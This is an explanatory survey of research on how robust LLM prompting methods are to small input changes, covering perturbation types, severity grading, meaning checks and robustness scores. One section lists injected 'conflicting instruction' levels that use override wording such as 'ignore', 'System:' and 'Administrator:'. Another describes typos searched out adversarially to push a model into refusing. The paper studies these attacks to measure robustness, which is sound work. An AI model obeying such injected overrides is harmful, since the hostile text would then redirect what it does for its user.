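# Measuring how robust prompting methods for language models are to small changes in the input

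## What does it mean for a prompting method to be robust to small changes in its input?

A large language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. The continuation can depend on details of the prompt that should not matter, such as a typo, a line break or the choice between two synonyms. Researchers who study prompt robustness measure how much such details affect the continuation. They also compare prompting methods, which are general ways of presenting a task to a model, to find out whether some are less sensitive to these details than others.

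Here is one question in three wordings. The example is invented, but it has the form of the cases in the literature.

- "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?"
- "A train sets off at 14:40. Its journey lasts 95 minutes. What is its arrival time?"
- "If a 95-minute train journey begins at 14:40, at what time does it end?"

The right answer is 16:15 for every wording. Suppose a model replies 16:15 to the first two wordings and 16:05 to the last. The arithmetic is the same each time, so the difference must come from either the wording or chance.

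A deliberate small change to the input is called a perturbation. The interesting perturbations preserve meaning. A usable test for this, from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), is that the change must not alter the expected answer or remove information the question needs. Researchers grade the strength of perturbations in severity levels.

### Prompts, templates and methods

The prompt is the whole text that the model receives. When researchers run a benchmark (a set of test questions with known answers), most of the prompt stays the same from one question to the next. This constant part is the template, which *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines as a string with placeholders where each question is inserted in turn. An example is "Answer with a time only: {question}".

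A prompting method is more general than a template, because many templates can carry out the same method. Three methods matter most here.

Direct prompting asks for the answer alone, with no written reasoning and no examples. "Answer with a time only" and "Reply with the arrival time and nothing else" are two templates for it.

Few-shot prompting places solved examples before the question. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write an input without examples as [P, x], an instruction P followed by a question x, and a few-shot input as [P, E, x], where E stands for the examples. In their experiments E was three examples drawn at random from the training data of the task. (They use "prompt" for P alone, which is narrower than the usage here.)

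Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, to add an hour and 35 minutes to 14:40, the model first adds the hour to get 15:40, then adds the 35 minutes to get 16:15. The template can ask for the steps, or the solved examples can demonstrate them, so a prompt can be both few-shot and chain-of-thought.

Some newer models have a built-in mode that produces reasoning steps regardless of the template. With these models, "direct prompting" describes only what the user requests, so researchers also have to report the reasoning setting. Romanou and colleagues, for example, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 with its internal reasoning at the minimal setting.

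### A model, a prompt or a method

The word "robustness" attaches to three different objects in this literature, and studies often slide from one to another.

A model's robustness is how well it handles altered inputs in general. Romanou and colleagues measure this by calculating, for each model, what share of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the perturbations rather than from some questions being harder than others. A buyer choosing between models would want this number.

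The robustness of a single prompt is how well it keeps working on a particular model under small changes. Zhu and colleagues studied this by searching for typos, synonyms and added sentences that, when applied to an instruction, would make a model fail across a whole dataset. They reasoned that one damaged instruction can spoil the answers to many undamaged questions. Because they searched for harmful changes, their results are closer to the worst case than to the effect of an ordinary user's mistake.

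The robustness of a prompting method is an average over many prompts that carry it out. Let R(m, t) be the robustness score, of whatever kind, that model m earns with template t on some set of questions. If the method c has templates t1 to tn, its score on that model is

R(m, c) = [R(m, t1) + … + R(m, tn)] / n.

The claim that chain-of-thought is more robust than direct prompting then means that R(m, CoT) exceeds R(m, direct) for the same m and the same questions. If each method is tested with only one template, a difference in R could come from either the method or the wording of its template.

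The model has to stay fixed because a template that works well on one model may work badly on another. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a given letter, average accuracy fell by 28 points for Flan-T5-large and rose by 46 points for Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that how well a layout works on one model only weakly predicts how well it works on another. So if one study tests chain-of-thought on one model and another tests direct prompting on a second, the difference between their results is weak evidence about the methods.

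The questions have to stay fixed because results on some questions change more easily than on others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased benchmark questions and counted how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. For GPT-4.1, the two differed on 3.1% of questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on 13.9% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

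It also matters whether the change is in the question or the template. Every method receives the same typo in a question, but typos in the template differ between methods because their templates contain different words. For example, a typo in the phrase that requests step-by-step reasoning can't be reproduced in a direct prompt, which has no such phrase.

In a small, tightly controlled experiment, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. Over 20 trials per prompt, the model never answered the bare question correctly, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding. The model and the question were constant, so the prompt caused the difference. But the experiment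 used one question with one template per condition and measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how robust either prompt is to small changes in the input.

### Stability and robustness

When the wording of an input changes, a prompting method's stability is how far its outputs stay the same, and its robustness is how far they stay correct. Measuring stability means comparing outputs with one another, while measuring robustness means comparing each output with the true answer. If a question has a single right answer, a perfectly robust method is also perfectly stable, because it always gives that answer, but a perfectly stable method may give the same wrong answer every time.

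Papers define robustness inconsistently. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes it as the degree to which an output remains "stable or correct", which puts two properties under one name, and notes that the field lacks standard definitions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses "stable" for high stability under small perturbations, "robust" for high stability under large ones, and "failure" for low stability under large ones. Readers who apply one paper's definition to another can easily misread its results.

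Crossing the two properties gives four cases. The table shows them for the train question, with four wordings and 16:15 as the right answer.

| Case | Answers to the four wordings | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 16:15, 16:15, 16:15, 16:15 | 4 of 4 |
| Stable and wrong | 16:05, 16:05, 16:05, 16:05 | 0 of 4 |
| Unstable and sometimes right | 16:15, 16:05, 16:15, 15:55 | 2 of 4 |
| Unstable and always wrong | 16:05, 15:55, 17:15, 16:05 | 0 of 4 |

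When a prompting method answers every version of an input incorrectly, its accuracy is zero whether it repeats one wrong answer or gives several different ones. Comparing the answers with one another distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show whether a repeated answer is correct.

Two measures from Faghih and colleagues correspond to cases in the table. The first is the share of questions that a model gets right on every wording, which is the "stable and right" case. The second is the share it gets right on at least one wording, which adds the "unstable and sometimes right" case. They interpret the second measure as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve, and for some models it exceeded ordinary accuracy by about 30 points. As the number of wordings grows, the first measure can only fall and the second can only rise, so the gap between them depends partly on how many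 wordings the researchers tried.

Average accuracy can stay the same while results on individual questions change. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, rephrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. Yet on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings, while its result changed on 23% of the questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The 23% also includes switches from a wrong answer to no answer, because the grading had a separate label for questions the model did not attempt.

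The "stable and wrong" case is the most misleading. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) to name the largest planet, phrasing the question ten ways. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and the most common one appeared twice. After they compressed the model by removing about a third of its parameters, six of the ten answers named the sun. Stability had tripled, but the most common answer was wrong. This was a single question put to one small model, so it shows only that such a case can occur.

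### Why the same input can give different outputs

Rewording is one source of variation. The other is chance, and it operates even when the input does not change at all.

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate procedure then picks one, usually at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the correct time, "16:15", has probability 0.7 and the wrong time, "16:05", has 0.3. At temperature 1, the model gives the wrong time in three runs out of ten. The probability of the wrong time falls to about 0.16 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.40 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches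 1. Flouro and Chadwick define this limit, greedy decoding, as choosing the most probable token at every step.

Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different token early on can change the rest of the text. A chain-of-thought response requires sampling many more tokens than a one-word answer, and its steps can differ between runs even when the final answers agree.

If researchers sample at a temperature above zero and run each wording once, they cannot tell whether an answer changed because of the wording or because of random sampling. Flouro and Chadwick, like Faghih and colleagues, avoid this problem by decoding deterministically, so the differences they report come from the input. Romanou and colleagues ran each input once and could not separate the two causes, so they treat their estimate of prompt effects as an upper bound when the model samples.

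Deterministic decoding hides near-ties. A model that gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49 will choose the first every time on identical input, but adding a comma may switch it to the second. Repeated sampling reveals these cases by estimating how often the model solves a problem in one particular wording. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) calls this the solve rate. It reports GSM8K problems whose solve rate rose drastically after a paraphrase, in one case to 100%, so the new wording had changed the probability of a correct answer.

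### Early findings, 2020 to 2024

What follows is history. It concerns models that developers have long since replaced, and later sections give the current evidence.

Natural language processing took the idea of testing for unchanged outputs from software engineering. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a toolkit that includes invariance tests, which alter the input in a way that should not affect the label and count a failure whenever the prediction changes. Swapping two neighbouring characters changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases. On the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, the same typo changed 18.2% of predictions by BERT and 12.0% by RoBERTa, two language models of the time that both scored about 91% on the ordinary test. The paper points out that invariance tests work on unlabelled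 data, which makes them tests of stability in the vocabulary used here.

Researchers turned their attention to prompts once people began to instruct general-purpose models in plain language. Sclar and colleagues varied only the layout of few-shot prompts, including the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the separators after them, the spacing, and the numbering of options. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten plausible layouts and measured the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The largest difference was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the median was 7.5. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) did not remove the effect. Changing the layout could also reverse which model did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different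 layout about 14% of the time.

Mizrahi and colleagues did the same for the wording of instructions on a larger scale, using about 5,000 paraphrases, 20 models and 39 tasks. On one reasoning task, a model ranked first of eleven under one paraphrase and ninth under another. In another example, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. Jumps that large may be partly due to the scoring method, a possibility that *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises in its title.

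They recommend evaluating on several templates instead of one and choosing the summary score by its purpose. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product can reasonably use the best score over all templates. They recommend the average for judging how well a model withstands rewording. The average also suits a prompting method, because a method has no single wording of its own.

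## How are input changes made, graded by strength and checked?

A robustness score depends on the changes researchers apply. If one study puts a single typo in each question and another puts a typo in every second word, the same prompting method will probably look more robust in the first. To interpret a score, a reader has to know what kind of change the researchers made, how strong it was, and whether it altered the question's correct answer.

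### The main kinds of change

Romanou and colleagues sort perturbations into four groups. Word-level changes alter characters or words inside the question. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrasing rewords the question.

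Samira Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* adds three types of change: irrelevant context, conflicting instructions, and layout changes that keep every word. The table shows all of these applied to the question about the 14:40 train.

| Kind | Example | Group in Brittlebench |
|---|---|---|
| Character noise | A trian leaves at 14:40 and the journy takes 95 minutes. | Word-level |
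| Spacing and punctuation | A train lea ves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes . | Word-level |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before the question and five after it | Padding |
| Added persona | You are an experienced railway clerk. A train leaves at 14:40… | Augmentation |
| Paraphrase | A train departs at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. | Paraphrasing |
| Layout | The same words, with each sentence on its own line after a dash | Closest to padding |
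| Irrelevant context | …The train has eight carriages. | None |
| Added instruction | …Perhaps consider subtracting the journey time. | None |

With multiple-choice questions, testers can also reorder the options or replace the labels A to D with other symbols. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often four model families kept to their most common answer under each kind of change. On questions with a fixed answer, the models did so 49% of the time for reordered options, 83% for new labels and about 94% for paraphrases, misspellings and synonyms. Reordering changes the letter of the right option, so a figure like the 49% is meaningful only if the scorer compares the contents of the chosen options, not their letters.

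### Counting edits

The simplest way to grade strength is to count the edits. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) put one, two, four or eight typos into each GSM8K maths problem and had models reason step by step. Each typo was a letter replaced by one from a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small and now long outdated model, fell from 43.7% on the clean questions to 38.6% with one typo, 35.4% with two, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight.

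The researchers chose those typos by search rather than at random. At each step, they found the words that most influenced the model's output and generated a batch of versions, each with a typo in one of those words. They kept the version that most raised the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." Four typos chosen this way lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 16.6 points, while four random ones lowered it by 4.5. For Gemma-7B, the random typos made no real difference, with accuracy going from 39.9% to 40.3%, while the chosen ones lowered it by about ten points. The number of typos therefore describes the strength of a change only if the selection method is also given.

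How much a given number of edits distorts the text also depends on the language. Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software converts it to Japanese script. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka", meaning participation. If the typist swaps two letters and enters "sanak", the software produces a nonsensical string, while a similar swap in English would produce only a slight misspelling. Mibayashi and Ohshima altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question. Swapped and mistyped keys lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. Writing Latin letters and digits in the wider Japanese form, which leaves them easy to read, had a limited effect.

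Like a count, the percentage of terms replaced doesn't fully capture how strong a change is, because the effect also depends on what replaces them. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested classifiers that sort medical papers by type and study design, replacing terms at rates of 30%, 50% and 100%. Replacing terms with different concepts lowered performance more than replacing them with synonyms.

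A study's default input changes can be surprisingly strong. In the main experiments of Romanou and colleagues, each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo. Merging and splitting affect each word with 30% probability, and padding adds five characters at each end of the text. The main losses they report from typos therefore apply to very messy writing and provide little evidence about the effect of a single typo.

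### Measuring how much the text changed

Researchers can measure the difference between the original and changed texts instead of counting edits. Golsefid does this on 100 grade-school maths problems with seven families of perturbation, each at five severity levels. The families are paraphrase, noisy input, formatting, irrelevant context, context load (extra text on the same topic that isn't needed to solve the problem), conflicting instructions, and "Knowledge Boundary", which makes the question unanswerable.

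A language model writes candidate versions of the input at a requested level of change. Golsefid then measures each candidate and records the level it reached, so a version requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. A model asked for a drastic paraphrase may produce a mild one, so plotting accuracy against the requested level could make the tested model look more robust than it is.

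For five of the seven families, the measured level depends on a quantity called magnitude:

magnitude = 1 − 2M / T

Golsefid computes the ratio 2M / T with *difflib*, a standard Python module for comparing sequences. T is the total number of characters in the original and perturbed texts. *difflib* finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then repeats the search in what remains to the left and right of that run. M is the number of matching characters, counted as the total length of all the runs.

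The sentence "Ann has 12 pens." has 16 characters, including spaces and the full stop. In capitals it becomes "ANN HAS 12 PENS." The longest run the two versions share is four characters long, "12" with the space on either side. The remaining matches are the first A, one more space and the full stop. M is therefore 7, T is 32, and the magnitude is 1 − 14/32, or about 0.56. The next table compares this change with three others, for the question of how many pens Ann has.

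| Change | New text | M | T | Magnitude | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | Ann has 12 pnes. | 15 | 32 | 0.06 | Yes |
| One digit changed | Ann has 13 pens. | 15 | 32 | 0.06 | No |
| Irrelevant sentence added | Ann has 12 pens. It is raining. | 16 | 47 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Capital letters | ANN HAS 12 PENS. | 7 | 32 | 0.56 | Yes |

The capitals don't change the problem, yet they score nine times as high as the new digit, which changes the answer. Golsefid's separate checks on meaning would keep the new digit out of the test set. But the example shows that magnitude measures how different two texts look, which is a poor guide to how much harder one is to answer.

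Magnitude also differs between additions and replacements. Adding k characters to a text of n characters, with no other changes, gives a magnitude of k / (2n + k). Doubling the length of a problem this way gives only 0.33, and matching the 0.56 of the capitals would take an addition more than two and a half times as long as the original. Golsefid partly allows for this by giving each family its own range of magnitudes for each level, so level 3 can correspond to different magnitudes in different families.

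The software has two quirks that affect the result. First, the order of the texts can matter. Python's documentation gives a similarity of 0.25 for "tide" compared with "diet" and 0.5 for "diet" compared with "tide". Second, once a text reaches 200 characters, the module by default treats any character that makes up more than about 1% of it as junk when looking for matches. Most common English letters exceed that share, so the module can miss matching stretches and give a long problem a higher magnitude than the same edit would give a short one. Many school maths problems have at least 200 characters, and the command printed in Golsefid's paper leaves this rule on.

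### Rating by rubric

Character counts are of little use for conflicting instructions, because a short command can be more disruptive than a long suggestion. For this family, Golsefid uses a rubric with five tiers of explicitness:

1. a mild suggestion, with words such as "perhaps" or "consider"
2. a hint to use the wrong operation
3. an explicit override, such as "ignore" or "disregard"
4. a command that claims authority, such as "System:" or "you must"
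5. an attack that claims a still higher rank, such as "Administrator:"

The strongest directive in the added sentences sets the level. The rubric is easy to apply consistently, but it rests on the assumption that blunter wording is harder for a model to resist. A polite hint that looks like part of the problem might mislead a model more than an obvious attack.

This family of changes also preserves meaning only loosely. The problem and its recorded answer stay the same, but the prompt now contains two incompatible requests. Counting the original answer as correct assumes that the model should ignore the later request, which is a judgment about whose instructions it should follow.

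The five "levels" of the Knowledge Boundary family are categories: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, a fabricated entity and an impossible premise. The correct response is to refuse or to point out the problem. The categories aren't ordered by strength, so a curve drawn through them doesn't show how accuracy changes as the input change gets stronger. They still affect the overall results, because Golsefid also pools all seven families by level. The pooled accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 0.98 on clean questions to 0.65 at level 5, and Golsefid attributes the sharp drop at that level to the impossible premises.

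### Are equal levels equally hard?

Researchers in image recognition used five-level severity scales before prompt testing began. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) and its later version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to a standard set of photographs. Each kind has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

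*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) explains that image corruptions differ in difficulty even at the same severity, so the benchmark normalizes each score by the score of a fixed baseline network. In *SwordBench* (2026), one type of noise visibly lowers the accuracy of the image model CLIP from severity 3 and another from severity 4. *SwordBench* also leaves out severity 5, because the damage often hides the object that the model is supposed to recognise. Text has an equivalent limit, since enough typos will make any question unreadable.

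Golsefid's results show the same mismatch between families. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini fell below 80% of its clean accuracy at the first level of irrelevant context, but never under formatting changes. The small open model phi4-mini fell below 80% of its clean accuracy at the second level of noisy input, but never under irrelevant context. Normalizing by a baseline model would only partly solve this, because families that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Comparing two prompting methods on the same model, at the same level of the same family, avoids the problem.

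### Checking that the meaning stays the same

If a perturbation changes the right answer, the scorer marks a correct reply to the new question as wrong. Researchers guard against this with automatic checks, judge models (language models that assess text) and human annotators.

Golsefid relies on automatic checks and judge models. One check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still present. Another uses a language model to test whether the new text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is. This works for paraphrases and typos, but it can miss harmful additions. For example, "Ann has 12 pens and gives away 3" entails "Ann has 12 pens", but the addition changes how many pens she has left. A judge model must therefore also confirm that added context is irrelevant or non-essential. Formatting changes skip the entailment test because they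 keep every word. For conflicting instructions, the judge is the only check on meaning.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed all the checks for their family. The other 1,200 include rejections for every reason, so they did not necessarily change the meaning. No human annotators reviewed the accepted tests, and Golsefid lists possible errors by the judge models as a limitation.

Romanou and colleagues also had people check the four word-level changes most likely to damage meaning: typos, deleted stopwords (small words such as "of" and "to"), merged words and split words. Three expert annotators examined 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and change, or 840 across six benchmarks, and decided whether the change had removed or altered anything needed to reach the original answer. GPT-5 then judged 100 samples per combination, or 2,400 in total, by the same test.

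The study's figure that 99.8% of cases preserve all crucial information comes from the judge, which found five failures. These came from changes such as splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting a small word that linked two quantities. The human annotators were probably stricter. They agreed with the judge in 94% of cases. If the judge found as few failures in the shared samples as it did overall, nearly all the disagreements must be cases that people considered damaged and the judge did not. That would put the human estimate of preserved meaning nearer 94%. Even the expert annotators disagreed with one another in about 11% of cases.

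Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues explain that the models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run even when the logic was right. The check on meaning covered six benchmarks, presumably the six multiple-choice sets among the eight in the study, so the 99.8% figure can't be relied on for code.

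Some studies compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 between original and perturbed questions, excluding paraphrases. A high value is weak evidence that the answer is unchanged, because two texts can be close in topic and wording but differ in a detail that changes the answer.

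Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024), in *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text*, combined up to five perturbations in each text and described the changes as preserving meaning, but their list included replacing words with antonyms. Their filter required a word overlap of at least 0.7, where overlap is the number of different words the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If a sentence has ten different words and one is replaced by its opposite, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so the reversed sentence passes. Similarity scores also depended heavily on the embedding model. After one perturbation, average similarity on a set of learners' essays was 98 out of 100 with an OpenAI embedding model and 50 with LLaMA. When the changes include antonyms, a similarity of 98 may show only that the embedding misses reversals of meaning.

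### Why a model's paraphrases may be easier

A paraphrase can make a question easier or harder without changing the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write paraphrases, and the effects were mostly small. Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than half a point under each of the three kinds of paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 1.8 to 3.2 points when the prompt contained no solved examples.

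These results could mean that models cope well with rewording. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model may replace unusual phrasing with more common wording when it rewrites a question, which would make the question easier to process than the original. Models may also do better on text written by models, just as judge models tend to favour their own output. Either effect would hide some of the harm that rewording by ordinary users might cause.

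The human ratings don't show whether paraphrases written by a model are easier for models. Three annotators scored the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, but they were judging faithfulness to the original, not difficulty. A better test would compare the model's paraphrases with human ones of the same questions. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found consistent losses with paraphrased instructions written by people. That fits the suspicion that model-written text is easier, although the models and the rewritten part of the prompt were different. Such text is not easier for every model, though. GPT-5 is an exception, since it lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on GPT-4o's paraphrases.

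### How accuracy changes with dose

Once researchers have a scale of severity, they can plot accuracy against it to get a degradation curve. Romanou and colleagues did this for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B by increasing the number of typos or padding characters in each prompt. Accuracy fell almost steadily as typos increased. The curves for padding were irregular. Extra spaces and line breaks often made little difference, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

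A curve can be irregular even when the severity scale is sound. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, flags every case in which success rises from one severity level to the next. As one model's camera images were compressed more heavily, its success rate went from 61% to 63.5% and back to 61%. *LIBERO-MOR* treats such reversals as a property of how the model behaves in its environment, not as evidence that the levels are in the wrong order. Some may be due to chance, since a few runs can produce a rise of 2.5 points. For text, a plausible explanation of the padding curves is that a model has seen some numbers of line breaks far more often than others in training, so five may be more unusual than ten.

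Real messages often contain several flaws at once. In a case study of Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, Romanou and colleagues applied perturbations in pairs. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to about 45%. The most harmful single perturbation for this model, padding with quotation marks, lowered its score by 16.5 points on average over six benchmarks. The second perturbation rarely undid the damage from the first. The order also mattered, because the second perturbation acts on text that the first has already altered. For example, splitting words and then adding typos gives a different result from adding typos and then splitting words. Adding up the losses from single perturbations can therefore give a poor estimate of their combined effect.

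## How do scores based on correct answers work?

Researchers compute a correctness score from a grid. Each row is a question, each column is a version of the input, such as the clean text or a text with typos, and each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Several formulas can reduce the grid to a single number, and two formulas applied to the same grid can give different results about which of two prompting methods is more robust.

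### A worked example

Suppose two prompting methods, S and T, answer five multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both answer each question in its original form (level 0) and with changes at three increasing levels of severity.

| Question | Right answer | S at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | T at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| 2 | B | B, B, B, B | B, B, B, B |
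| 3 | C | A, A, A, A | C, C, C, C |
| 4 | D | A, A, A, A | D, D, D, B |
| 5 | A | B, B, B, B | A, A, C, B |
| Accuracy | | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 |

S never changes an answer, but only its answers to questions 1 and 2 are right. T gets every question right on clean input, then gets question 5 wrong from level 2 onwards and question 4 wrong at level 3.

### Losses relative to clean accuracy

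The simplest correctness score is the number of percentage points lost. Zhu and colleagues argued that this is hard to compare across tasks and models that start from different baselines, so they introduced the performance drop rate (PDR):

PDR = 1 − (perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy)

T has a PDR of 0 at level 1, 0.2 at level 2 and 0.4 at level 3, for an average of 0.2. S has a PDR of 0 at every level. A negative PDR means that the perturbation improved the result.

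The formula works with any measure of quality, not just accuracy. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies it to ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording an output shares with a reference text. Its overall risk score combines the absolute value of the PDR with other quantities, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the ratio itself, accuracy under faults divided by baseline accuracy, and caps it at 1. The cap stops gains on one test from cancelling losses on another. It also introduces a slight bias, because when accuracy varies only by chance, the cap removes only the rises and the average comes out below 1.

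A few extreme values can distort an average PDR, because the PDR can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If clean accuracy is 5% and perturbed accuracy is 35%, the PDR is −6, and it would take many ordinary losses to balance that one value. Zhu and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B with instructions they had altered to mislead another model, Flan-T5-large. For one method of replacing words, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. That average probably reflects a few cases with very low clean scores, rather than the altered instructions generally more than doubling Vicuna's score.

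Guessing also distorts the score, because a method that picks at random among four options is still right about 25% of the time. If clean accuracy is a and chance accuracy is c, a method's PDR can reach at most 1 − c/a before it is merely guessing. Weak methods therefore look robust because their accuracy has little room to fall. With four options, a method at 30% can lose at most 17% of its accuracy, while one at 90% can lose 72%.

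*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) leaves out the smallest Llama model for this reason. The study measures how well a classifier can tell true statements from false ones by reading a model's internal activity, and how fast this ability declines as the statements become less like familiar text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the smallest model started at 0.59, while the larger Llama models started at 0.94 to 0.98. Its score had less room to fall, so its decline would have been shallower than theirs however robust it was.

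A direct remedy is to measure only the part of accuracy that lies above chance. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the share of it that a system keeps:

R = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − c) / (clean accuracy − c)

At level 3, T scores 0.35 above chance, down from its original 0.75, so R is 47. Results from Romanou and colleagues show how much the choice of formula matters. Typos lowered the average scores of GPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on six multiple-choice benchmarks by exactly the same number of points. The last column is approximate because it assumes that chance is 25% on every benchmark.

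| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Points lost | PDR | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 64.65% | 9.32 | 0.13 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 34.16% | 9.32 | 0.21 | 50 |

The two models are equally robust when measured by points lost, but R shows that Llama lost half of its accuracy above chance and GPT-5 lost about a fifth. R is the fairest of these scores for multiple-choice questions, but it becomes erratic when clean accuracy is close to chance. If a method starts at 27%, losing a single point halves its R. R also doesn't reveal that S has only a small advantage over guessing, because S keeps 100% of that advantage.

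*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also separates two reasons why accuracy falls. A perturbation may remove information that the model needs, or it may push the model towards one option, such as always choosing A. To remove the second effect, the study takes the model's score for each option, subtracts that option's average score over all questions, and picks the option with the highest result. This correction doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require the model's option scores, which many commercial models don't provide.

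### Differences between templates

When the versions of the input are templates and none of them is the natural baseline, researchers usually report how widely accuracy varies. Sclar and colleagues define the spread as

spread = highest accuracy over all templates − lowest accuracy over all templates

If the four levels in the example were four templates, the spread would be 0 for S and 0.4 for T. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, would be 0 for S and about 0.17 for T, whose mean accuracy is 0.85. The version of the formula that divides by three instead of four gives about 0.19 for T.

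The spread depends heavily on how many templates the researchers try, because a new template can widen the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy but never narrow it. Suppose accuracy across all possible templates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The expected spread for the same method is then 2.3 points with two templates, 6.2 with ten and 10 with a hundred. Sclar and colleagues therefore describe the spreads they found with ten layouts as lower bounds.

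Testing every layout on every question is expensive, so they also wrote a search program, FormatSpread. It spends half of a fixed budget looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst. At each step it tests a layout on a small batch of new questions, more often picking layouts that are likely to be the one it is looking for. For GPT-3.5, the program searched 320 layouts on each of 53 tasks at an average cost of under $10 per task. The median spread between the best and worst layouts it found was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

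Unlike the spread, the standard deviation doesn't keep growing as researchers add templates. But both are calculated from each template's overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual questions. If each of five templates makes the method fail on a different one of five questions, every template has an accuracy of 80%. The spread and the standard deviation are then both zero, even though the method answers none of the questions correctly with every template. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to scores calculated over a whole dataset and proposes measuring sensitivity one question at a time.

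### Scores calculated for each question

Worst-case accuracy is the measure that Faghih and colleagues used for answers that are both stable and right:

worst-case accuracy = number of questions right on every version / number of questions

It is 0.4 for S and 0.6 for T. For the five wordings that each spoil a different question, it is 0.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. They gave each model eleven wordings of every request, and a judge model estimated the probability that each reply was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. They averaged the lowest result for each request across all requests, and did the same with the highest. Llama-2-70B-chat, a large open model of the time, averaged 29.2% over all wordings, 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and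 54.9% on the best.

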